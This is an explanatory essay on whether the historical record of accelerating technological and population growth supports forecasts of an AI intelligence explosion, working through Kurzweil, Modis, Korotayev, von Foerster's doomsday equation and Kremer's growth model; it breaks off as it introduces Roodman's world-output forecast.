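# Human history as evidence for accelerating progress and an intelligence explosion

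## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Human technology has changed at very different speeds in different periods, and several writers treat that record as evidence about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Foragers made much the same tools for tens of thousands of years, while people in industrial societies see their tools replaced several times in a lifetime. If greater knowledge explains the difference, machines that add to knowledge faster than people do might speed up technological change again, perhaps abruptly. Writers on AI call such an abrupt speedup an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems.

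*Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, farming began about 12,000 years ago, and industrial production took hold in Britain in the later 1700s. Foraging fills about 96% of the history of the species, and industry less than a tenth of 1%. Stone tools are older than the species. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) dates the first ones to 3.4 million years ago and the controlled use of fire to 2.4 million years later. World History Encyclopedia's *Stone Age Tools* dates the first known tools to 2.6 million years ago, so the early dates are quite uncertain. The palaeontologist Nicholas Longrich describes chipped flakes and crude choppers, then hand axes a million years later, and then occasional fire. In his account, change sped up only about 500,000 years ago.

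A forager born 50,000 years ago almost certainly used the same kinds of tools throughout their life as their great-grandparents had. A farmer was only slightly more likely to see something new. According to Our World in Data, agriculture, writing and the wheel arrived several thousand years apart. People improved their ploughs and crops in between, but hardly anyone lived through an invention as major as those three. By contrast, someone born in 1895 could have heard about the Wright brothers' first flight as a child and watched the moon landing 66 years later.

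### From the record to AI

Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), an essay on the blog Wait But Why, takes the step from this comparison to AI for a popular audience. Urban imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where cars, video calls and recorded music might shock him so badly that he dies. If the man wanted to do the same to someone else, bringing a person from 1500 to 1750 would not work, because that person would be surprised but would survive. He would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming, and a forager from that date would have to go back more than 100,000 years further. Urban calls the time needed for this much progress a "Die Progress Unit". It took over 100,000 years among foragers, about 12,000 years after farming began, and a couple of hundred years after industry.

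Urban argues that advanced societies can progress faster "because they're more advanced". He takes the pattern from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who calls it the law of accelerating returns. He treats self-improving AI as the extreme case, in which each gain in intelligence makes the machine better at improving itself, so each leap is larger than the one before.

The mathematician I. J. Good had described that loop fifty years earlier. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In the passage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*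 (2014) reprints, Good argues from a definition to a forecast without using any history. He doesn't say how much better each machine would be than the last. There would be no explosion if the gains kept halving. If the first machine designed one 10% better than itself, that machine designed one 5% better, the next gain was 2.5% and so on, no machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

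In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

With the history and the loop side by side, the argument comes to this:

1. Later societies progressed faster than earlier ones.
2. They did so because they had more knowledge, more minds, or both.
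3. Advanced AI would greatly increase the stock of knowledge, the number of minds at work, or both.
4. So the rate of progress could jump.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical, and premise 3 concerns AI. The conclusion in line 4 also needs the unlisted assumption that knowledge and numbers would have the same effects through machines as they had through people, and at a similar strength.

Premise 2 is harder to establish than premise 1 because it is a claim about causes. Later societies also had more energy, wider trade and different governments, any of which might partly explain their faster progress. The premise also combines two causes, knowledge and population, which writers weight differently. Urban emphasises knowledge, arguing that people in the nineteenth century knew more than people in the fifteenth. Bostrom gives more weight to population, arguing that more people had more ideas, and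 that denser settlement let ideas spread and let some individuals specialise. *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2024) explains why population matters in economists' models. A larger population produces more ideas, and each person can use all of them because ideas are "non-rival", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everybody else. In these models, population size determines the speed of history, so a larger population goes through the same events sooner.

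On premise 3, Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could support a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

One can keep the conclusion and drop premise 2. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes an "ignorance perspective" on growth, in which someone who trusts no theory of why growth sped up still knows that it did, and would be rash to rule out another speed-up. This claim is much weaker, and it gives no reason to expect AI in particular to cause the next one. Bostrom opens his book with the history of growth but says that he places little weight on it, and that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on extrapolating past economic growth. If he is right, a flaw in premises 1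 and 2 would remove one reason to believe the forecast but would not undermine Good's loop, which depends on facts about AI.

### Amounts and rates

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what "faster" means. Progress can mean an absolute increase, such as the value of goods added in a year, or a proportional increase, called the growth rate, which is the percentage by which output or technology rises.

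An economy of size 100 that grows at a constant 2% a year reaches about 724 after a century. It gains about 624 in that century and about 4,500 in the next, which is seven times as much, even though it doubles every 35 years throughout. In such an economy, more happens in every century than in the one before, so that pattern on its own is not evidence that the growth rate has risen.

Urban's thought experiment has this difficulty. If a Die Progress Unit is a fixed amount of change, steady percentage growth is enough to make each unit take less time than the last. If it is a fixed multiple, such as a hundredfold improvement in what people can do, shorter units mean that the growth rate itself rose. Urban does not say which he means, and a traveller's shock does not settle it.

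Bostrom's own comparison uses a better-defined measure, the time humanity needed to add enough productive capacity to sustain another million people at subsistence level. A few hundred thousand years ago, this took on the order of a million years. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and today the world economy grows by that much every ninety minutes. This comparison too looks quite different when converted into rates.

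The drop from two centuries to ninety minutes is a speed-up of more than a millionfold. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom cites, estimates that farming economies doubled about every 900 years, or roughly 0.08% growth a year. Bostrom's projections for this century, which assume that the pace of the past fifty years continues, imply about 4%. On those figures, the growth rate rose about fiftyfold. The remaining factor of more than 20,000 comes from the size of the modern economy, since 4% of a much larger economy equals many more subsistence incomes. This arithmetic is crude because it applies an average for the whole farming era to a single date within it, but no reasonable correction would close the gap between the two factors.

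A factor of fifty is still a real acceleration, and premise 1 holds in its proportional form for the shift from farming to industry. The evidence for it is weaker within the industrial period. Urban claims that the world changed more from 1985 to 2015 than from 1955 to 1985 because it was more advanced in the later period. But Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, describes growth as "pretty steady" over the last few generations and as greatly accelerated only when viewed over a much longer period. Both men expect AI to matter enormously, but they disagree about the historical record.

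### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. It has a fixed doubling time, so it does not accelerate in proportional terms, though people often use "exponential" for anything that rises steeply. Hyperbolic growth does accelerate in proportional terms, because its growth rate rises with the size of the thing that is growing. Some economists have fitted hyperbolic curves to the long historical record.

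Suppose a population of 100 million doubles in 1,000 years, then in 500, then in 250, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The intervals never add up to more than 2,000 years, however many there are, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time and the population would be infinite in year 2,000. The table shows this series beside an exponential one with the same starting point.

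| Year | Hyperbolic population | Its growth rate at that date | Exponential population (doubles every 1,000 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 0.05% a year | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 200 million | 0.1% | 200 million |
| 1,500 | 400 million | 0.2% | 283 million |
| 1,750 | 800 million | 0.4% | 336 million |
| 1,875 | 1.6 billion | 0.8% | 367 million |
| 2,000 | infinite | infinite | 400 million |

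Each population in the second column is 200 billion divided by the number of years left before year 2,000, so the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. For the first thousand years the two series would be hard to tell apart, particularly with estimates as rough as those for the ancient world, but after that they diverge sharply.

A population can't become infinite, so something has to interrupt a hyperbolic trend before the date when the formula reaches infinity, but the formula doesn't show what will interrupt it or when. The record may also not be one smooth curve. Hanson describes it as a few long periods of exponential growth with jumps between them, which looks much the same over a long enough timescale. Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, regards farming, the printing press, steam power and AI as forms that one deeper acceleration took at different dates, but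 he is unsure whether the underlying curve is smooth or comes in pieces.

### The ideas equation

Economists have a compact way of writing premise 2 down. Versions of it appear in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026):

**growth rate of technology = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)**

A is the level of technology. L is the number of people, or AI workers, who produce ideas. The constant δ (delta) only scales the result. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of technology. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that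 the same researchers produce. If β is zero, past discoveries neither help nor hinder the next ones.

Put Urban's explanation into these terms and it looks odd. He holds that societies progress faster because they are more advanced, which is to say because A is high. But when β is above zero, a high A directly slows growth, since the easy discoveries have gone. Being advanced can then speed a society up only by a roundabout route, in which better technology raises L. (A negative β, where each discovery makes the next one easier, would rescue the direct version.)

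The growth of technology therefore depends heavily on what determines L. If L grows at a constant rate regardless of technology, technology eventually grows at a constant rate too, equal to λ/β times the growth rate of L. With λ at 1, β at 2 and a research workforce growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year indefinitely, without an explosion. If L instead rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λ−β). As technology advances, that rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if β is larger. The hyperbolic series in the table is the case in which λ is 1 and β is zero.

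The main positions on history and AI differ largely in what they assume about these quantities. On one account of the centuries before industry, better technology fed more people, so L rose with A and growth sped up. In rich modern countries, extra output no longer leads to more children, and L grows only as fast as population and research budgets allow. Those who expect an explosion think AI would make L rise with A again, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes such efficiency gains as population growth for AI labour. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI research were fully automated, efficiency gains at their current pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that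 much. A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect no explosion if they think β is large.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that technology would advance about fiftyfold in the decade after AI research effort matches human research effort, as much as it would in more than 300 years at the ordinary pace. This calculation uses what the paper treats as a conservative estimate of growth in AI research effort. The result also depends on the exponents, and the paper concedes that λ is difficult to estimate for a whole economy because its effects are hard to separate from those of β. If a country hires many more researchers and its growth rate stays flat, the researchers may be getting in each other's way or the ideas may be running out, and the growth figures look much the same in both cases. The difference would matter a good deal for AI. If L suddenly rose a thousandfold,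 the growth rate would at first rise a thousandfold with λ at 1 but only about thirtyfold with λ at 0.5, while β would determine how long the surge lasted.

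## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Urban took his pattern from Kurzweil, an inventor who presents it as a general law of evolution. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. For example, DNA gave life a way to record the results of its experiments, so later experiments went faster. Similarly, computers help engineers design better computers. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he expects the interval between major advances to keep shrinking, as he thinks it has since the first cells.

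Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. Progress continues because people switch to another method when the old one stops improving. Computing power per dollar kept rising through five such methods, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. By his figures, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

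The essay includes a small model of this, in which the power of computers is proportional to knowledge about building them, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the power of the computers in use. This loop alone gives ordinary exponential growth. To make the growth rate itself rise, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, which he assumes grows exponentially and independently of the loop. In the ideas equation, spending replaces L, λ is 1 and β is zero. The growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially, which he calls "double" exponential growth, but it stays finite at every date. For a hyperbolic curve, spending would have to rise in proportion to knowledge.

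Setting β to zero is the contentious part because it means that no discovery makes the next one harder. Kurzweil defends this by arguing that a new method brings a fresh supply of easy gains. Four successful replacements in one industry support his argument fairly well for computing, but only weakly for technology as a whole.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then equals 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and so on up to 10,240 for the last, and the ten decades add up to 20,460 years. The same method gives his figure of a century of progress in the first 25 years. It also makes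 the whole twentieth century equivalent to about 20 years, which matches the estimate in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the total for this century is about 14,800 years.

Most of the 20,000 years comes from counting amounts of progress instead of growth rates. If the amount of progress per year doubles every decade, the total can be growing at a steady 7% a year. A world economy growing at a constant 4% would add about 1,260 years' worth of output growth in a century, measured at the pace of the first year. Kurzweil's estimate depends on the ten-year doubling time, not on his additional belief that the proportional rate is rising. He never defines a unit of progress that would let anyone check that doubling time.

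Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean the period when change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still expects it around 2045. He explains there that the word is a metaphor, and he does not predict that rates of change will become infinite.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil plots major events from the origin of the galaxy to the computer age to show that the time between them has shortened throughout history. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten, and billions of years and single decades fit on one page.

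The data for one version came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became Kurzweil's most persistent critic. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he pooled 302 events from fifteen timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The events clustered around certain dates, and Modis replaced each cluster with one "canonical milestone" at its average date, which left 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. Averaging put agriculture at 19,200 years ago, some 7,000 years too early, and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs too late, as Modis acknowledges.

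The table works out the intervals for six of his milestones.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone | Interval as a share of the time left until 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1.045 billion | 616 million | 59% |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% |
| The wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
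| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |

The last column shows why the line is straight. If every interval is about half of the time left until the present, an event ten times closer to the present has an interval ten times shorter, which gives a straight line on two logarithmic scales. The intervals must also keep shrinking as events approach a fixed end date, as the doubling times did in the hyperbolic population series. In the full list, the share is between 35% and 75% for every interval except the last, where it is 90%.

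So the line is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out the error. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history with mathematical models, divided one by each interval to get a rate in milestones per year, and fitted this equation:

**rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)**

Here t is the calendar year. In 1829, 200 years before the end date, the rate is about one milestone per century, and in the year 29 it is about one per thousand years. In 2029 it would be infinite. The equation accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data, while the best exponential curve accounts for 28%. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives nearly the same equation, with an end date of 2027.

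A fit of 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds because the data run from billions of years down to decades. Over such a range, the fit hardly changes whether an interval is a third or three quarters of the time left.

Korotayev interprets 2029 as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will begin a long slowdown, rather than as a date when progress becomes infinite. He maintains this interpretation in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). It is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the equation implies a slowdown.

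Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, suggest why the curve might have this shape. If new things are combinations of existing ones, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of existing things, and milestones then arrive at a rate that follows Korotayev's equation. The infinity appears only when they treat time as continuous. In separate time steps, the same model's growth is explosive but finite at every date. They warn against using their fitted values for long-term prediction. They also think Korotayev is wrong to equate this curve with the similar one for world population, because population itself grows hyperbolically, while here only the rate at which milestones arrive does.

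### Modis and the levelling off

Modis draws the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil from the same data. He assumes all the milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by another after 50 years therefore brought twice as much change as one followed by another after 100. He then fits an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve, which is the shape of an S-curve's growth rate, to the resulting figures.

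Modis found that the bell curve fitted slightly better than the exponential, but he called this a weak argument. The curves differ much more in their forecasts than in their fit. On the exponential curve, milestones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and by 2022 there would be a new one every six days. On the bell curve, the next were due in 2033 and 2078. Modis later reported, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that none of the exponential curve's three early milestones had appeared.

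In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis counts AI as a milestone, dates it to 2023 and expects the next around 2050. The exponential curve fits this poorly because it predicted many more milestones by then, but AI also came ten years earlier than the bell curve predicted. The decline in Modis's curve is so far only an extrapolation, since on his own dates the intervals between milestones have not begun to lengthen. It took 46 years to get from nuclear energy and the transistor to the Internet, and 28 from the Internet to AI.

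The milestones also vary between lists. The 2012 list places the domestication of fire 230,000 years after the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, while the 2026 list places it 400,000 years before.

Modis's general argument for S-curves is that growth in nature always meets a limit. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show where the limit is. By his calculation, an S-curve looks much like an exponential until it has covered about 13% of the distance to its ceiling. The S-curve he fits to recent world population levels off at around 9 billion people, while the one he fits to population since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. In 2005 he put the ceiling for Internet use in the United States at 72% of the population, but usage has since passed 90%.

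### Do people just list recent events more finely?

Both readings take the crowding of milestones as a fact about history. It might instead be a fact about the people who write lists.

Suppose that one important event happened every year for the past 5,120 years, so that nothing ever sped up. A historian who wants a short list picks the events from 10, 20, 40 and 80 years ago, doubling the distance each time until the tenth entry, 5,120 years back. The interval after the oldest entry is 2,560 years, and the interval after the entry from 40 years ago is 20. Each interval between entries is exactly half the time from its first event to the present, so the list gives a straight line with the same slope as Kurzweil's. Only the historian's selectivity changed, from keeping one event in 2,560 in the oldest stretch to one in ten in the most recent, and if the historian had made the list the same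 way in 1900, history would have seemed to converge on 1900.

Modis raises the objection himself, playing devil's advocate in an afterthought. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will. He concedes that fading memory alone would explain the pattern.

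The usual reply is that lists by different people in different fields agree. Modis drew on astronomers, biologists and historians, and Panov's list, which Korotayev describes as completely independent, leads to almost the same date. Such agreement guards well against one author's quirks, but not against a bias that all the authors share, and they all looked back from about the same date, using records that get thinner with age. Modis also counts only twelve of his fifteen timelines as independent. He supplied the dates for one of the other three himself, and another consisted of his own guesses.

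So the reply fails, and we can't use the chart to tell real acceleration from selective memory. Progress may well have accelerated anyway, as the growth figures for farming and industry suggest. Better evidence would come from lists that people made centuries ago, or from quantities that nobody has to select by importance, such as the number of people alive.

### An old argument about the near future

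The idea of a law of accelerating progress predates Kurzweil. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams. In "A Law of Acceleration" (1904), Adams inferred from the doubling rate of coal output that technology as a whole had long been growing exponentially. Five years later he extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Progress is fast, but this prediction did not come true.

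Fisher and Severini object mainly to Kurzweil's certainty. He starts with the record of computer chips, extends it to all technology and then to the whole universe, and ends by calling the Singularity our "destiny". They see much the same habit in his opponent Modis, who disagrees about which curve to fit but also assumes that a single curve can cover everything from the first stars to the Internet. They think more careful writers have picked up this confidence too. Bostrom rejects Kurzweil's argument and relies on surveys of AI experts, but those experts may have got their expectations from people like Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini also worry that belief in the Singularity could be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that think advanced AI is inevitable will race to build it first.

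Their criticism is valid against anyone who treats the milestone chart as proof. But they go too far when they add that anyone who expects AI to match people across a wide range of tasks must also show that technology in general will keep growing exponentially. AI could reach that level through progress in AI alone, even if aircraft, medicines and farming hardly improved.

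## Growth that speeds up as population and ideas grow

Population counts avoid the selection problem in Kurzweil's milestone chart. They also provide a test of the strongest economic argument that progress leads to more progress, which is that more people produce more ideas and, in a farming society, better ideas help feed more people. If this loop drove history, population should have grown faster as it got larger.

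### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) tested that prediction on world population. It started from the usual picture in biology, in which crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly makes survival harder for the others and the population levels off. But people can communicate and therefore cooperate. As their coalitions grow, the whole population comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature, and extra members may make that player stronger. Births minus deaths per person would then rise with the number of people.

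The paper doesn't derive how steep the rise should be. It makes the growth rate proportional to a power of the population and lets the data determine the power. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copied from one another. Their best fit was:

**population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99**

Here t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly hyperbolic, with a growth rate proportional to the population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the end date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way.

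Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that the forecast had been getting more accurate for centuries. By their reckoning, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards for fun, which put the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### After the date passed

The population did not become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, the date the formula gives. The table compares the formula with population figures for 1960 to 1990 from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), for 2023 from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), and for the month before that date from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

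| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion |
| October 2026 | about 2 trillion | 8.3 billion |

For thirty years the real population exceeded the formula's predictions. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says the formula began to falter around 1993. But *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) dates the change to about six decades ago.

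The dates differ because the growth rate began to fall well before the population dropped below the formula's projection. In the 1960s the population grew by about 2% a year, while the formula implied 1.5% at the start of the decade. By the 1980s actual growth had fallen to 1.8%, while the formula implied 2.1% and rising. The population was still above the projection then, and didn't fall below it until the 1990s.

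The prediction's margin of error runs until May 2032, but it can already be rejected. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that birth rates have roughly halved since 1960, and many governments now worry about having too few babies.

The exact day was certainly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date does fall in mid-November, but a margin of 5.5 years makes the choice of day meaningless. The prediction of an infinite population was a joke too, although Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* described von Foerster as crying extinction "with earnest and scholarly equations". But the equation did fit the data, and the worry about population was real. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its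 1960 level. Cohen objects that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is a fair criticism of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which called for smaller families. Von Foerster just didn't foresee that families would shrink without a control mechanism.

Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks its larger point was that extrapolating from people's past behaviour fails because people adapt (Rocha 2026, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*). If he is right, the paper was partly a warning against the kind of explosive-growth forecasts that later writers built on it. His reading is hard to confirm because the paper's text is deadpan.

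The curve may also describe earlier centuries badly, although its failure after 1990 doesn't show this. The physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the record from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found the steep hyperbolic curve only between about 1700 and 2000, with an end date of 2030. Before 1700, growth accelerated along a much flatter curve, and the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled at the changeover. The 1960 formula is also far from more recent estimates of early population. It gives about 95 million people in AD 1, while the series in Kremer has 170 million.

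Yakovenko attributes the changeover to industry and fossil fuels. His replacement curve has world population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030, but the actual population has probably passed that figure already.

### Kremer's model

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that growth rises with numbers and showed that the assumption fitted. The economist Michael Kremer explained why it might be true, by combining Thomas Malthus's theory of population with the modern theory of ideas. In the notation of the ideas equation, the model starts with what a society produces:

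**output = A · L^α**

A is the level of technology and L is the number of people. The exponent α (alpha) is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. If α is 2/3, doubling the number of farmers on the same land raises the harvest by only 59%, so each farmer has about a fifth less to eat.

The second step comes from Malthus. When income per person is above subsistence, more children survive and the population grows, which spreads the harvest more thinly until income is back where it started. When income is below subsistence, the population shrinks. A society like this is a Malthusian economy, in which better technology ends up as more people instead of richer people. Setting income per person, which is A · L^(α−1), equal to a constant gives:

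**L is proportional to A^(1/(1−α))**

With α at 2/3, the exponent is 3, so a 10% improvement in technology supports 33% more people at the same standard of living. For small changes, population grows three times as fast as technology.

The third step is the ideas equation with λ at 1 and β at zero, so technology grows at the rate δ · L. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, the two halves combine into:

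**growth rate of population = δ · L / (1−α)**

The growth rate is proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with an exponent of exactly 1. In the model, each person's chance of inventing something stays the same, and growth speeds up only because the number of people rises.

Populous countries have often been poor and produced few inventions, which is an obvious objection to the idea that larger populations speed up growth. One of Kremer's two answers is that countries borrow from each other, so the population that matters is everyone whose inventions can eventually reach a country. Belgium is rich because it can use technology from the whole world, and its own small population hardly matters.

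His other answer concerns the possibility that poorer people invent less. If a country's population rises for a reason unrelated to technology, such as a change in how many children people want, income per person falls. But with α at 2/3, total invention would fall only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of their income. In the long run, the problem doesn't arise in the model, because population grows as technology improves, which keeps income per person constant.

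### How hard ideas can get before growth stops accelerating

Kremer's simple model sets β to zero, which was also the weak point in Kurzweil's model. Unlike Kurzweil's, Kremer's conclusion still holds when ideas get harder to find, at least up to a point. He uses a more general research equation from the economist Charles Jones, which is the ideas equation with λ and β left free.

Suppose technology improves by 1%. Population then rises by about 1/(1−α) per cent, which raises research output by λ/(1−α) per cent. Meanwhile the improvement makes further progress β per cent harder. Growth speeds up if the first effect is larger than the second:

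**λ/(1−α) > β**

When L rises only in proportion to A, the condition is λ > β. The Malthusian condition is easier to meet because population responds more strongly to technology. With λ at 1 and α at 2/3, growth accelerates for any β below 3, but the acceleration weakens as β rises. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate when β is 0, raises it by 59% when β is 1, and raises it by 26% when β is 2. When β is 3, growth is exponential.

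The threshold depends on land's share of output (1−α). Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of that share. Land matters less if society also accumulates tools, buildings and livestock as it grows. If land's share is a tenth, growth accelerates as long as β is below 10. So the Malthusian loop can still produce accelerating growth even if inventors pick the easy ideas first.

The condition fails, however small β is, when people stop having more children as their incomes rise. This happens in Kremer's fuller model, where population growth is limited because people can raise only so many children. Once technology improves faster than the population can keep up with, income per person starts to rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Population growth then peaks and declines. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) likewise presents a growth model in which living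 standards barely change for thousands of years and then rise sharply.

This explains the slowdown after 1960 better than von Foerster's idea of crowding without famine did. It also means the same theory predicts acceleration if families make one set of choices and steady or slowing growth if they make another.

### A million years of population

Kremer tested the simple model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. For each of 37 periods he compared the population at the start with its average growth rate until the next estimate. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, there would be no connection between the two. He found:

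**growth rate in % a year = 0.524 × population in billions**

The standard error of the coefficient is 0.026, and the constant term is almost exactly zero, as the model predicts. Population size accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Starting from the 1960 population of 3 billion, the equation gives an infinite population in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

The table shows how well the line fits at different dates.

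| Start of period | Population | Actual growth a year | Growth by Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 200 | 190 million | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
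| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The fit is good from about 1500 to 1960 and loose before that. In 1000 BC the population was growing about five times as fast as the line implies, and for several centuries after AD 200 it hardly grew. The 92% depends heavily on the last few rows, because the ancient growth rates are all so close to zero that the line is never far from them. When Kremer gives more weight to long periods, the share falls to 62%, although the coefficient barely changes.

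Still, the trend also appears before the industrial era. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. Three other historical series also show growth rising with population, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82.

Estimates for the distant past are rough, but Kremer points out that random errors would work against his hypothesis. If historians undercount the population at one date, growth until the next date looks faster than it was, so small populations seem to grow quickly. An error that all the historians shared would be more serious.

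A harder problem is that the regression confirms the acceleration but can't show that extra inventors caused it. A population whose growth speeds up for any reason will grow faster when it is larger. Kremer admits that another variable might explain the data, though few candidates grew fast enough. For evidence on the cause, he compares regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years and finds that the larger ones had advanced further.

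Kremer can rule out one rival explanation, that population had no effect on invention and technology sped up entirely by itself. This is the literal version of Urban's claim that societies progress faster because they are more advanced. In the ideas equation, λ would then be zero, and β would have to be about −3 to match the population record, so each doubling of technology would raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anything like eightfold. Knowledge could have sped up its own growth earlier and then stopped doing so, but Kremer says it would be odd for this to happen just as science became more systematic.

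Neither population history nor modern growth figures alone can separate λ from β, so Kremer combines both kinds of data. If technology grows by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, and population growth used to be proportional to population, then λ is 1.2 and β is 0.6.

These numbers are optimistic. A λ of 1.2 means that doubling the number of inventors more than doubles the growth rate, which would require the benefits of specialising and sharing ideas to always outweigh the waste from duplicated work. The calculation also uses population growth as a proxy for growth in research effort, but the number of professional researchers has risen much faster. Accounting for this would make β considerably larger relative to λ.

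### Roodman's forecast from world output

Because people now use extra income more to raise their living standards than to have more children, population is no longer a good measure of a society's capacity to invent. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore replaced it with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he calls his approach an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases rather than the details of the present one.

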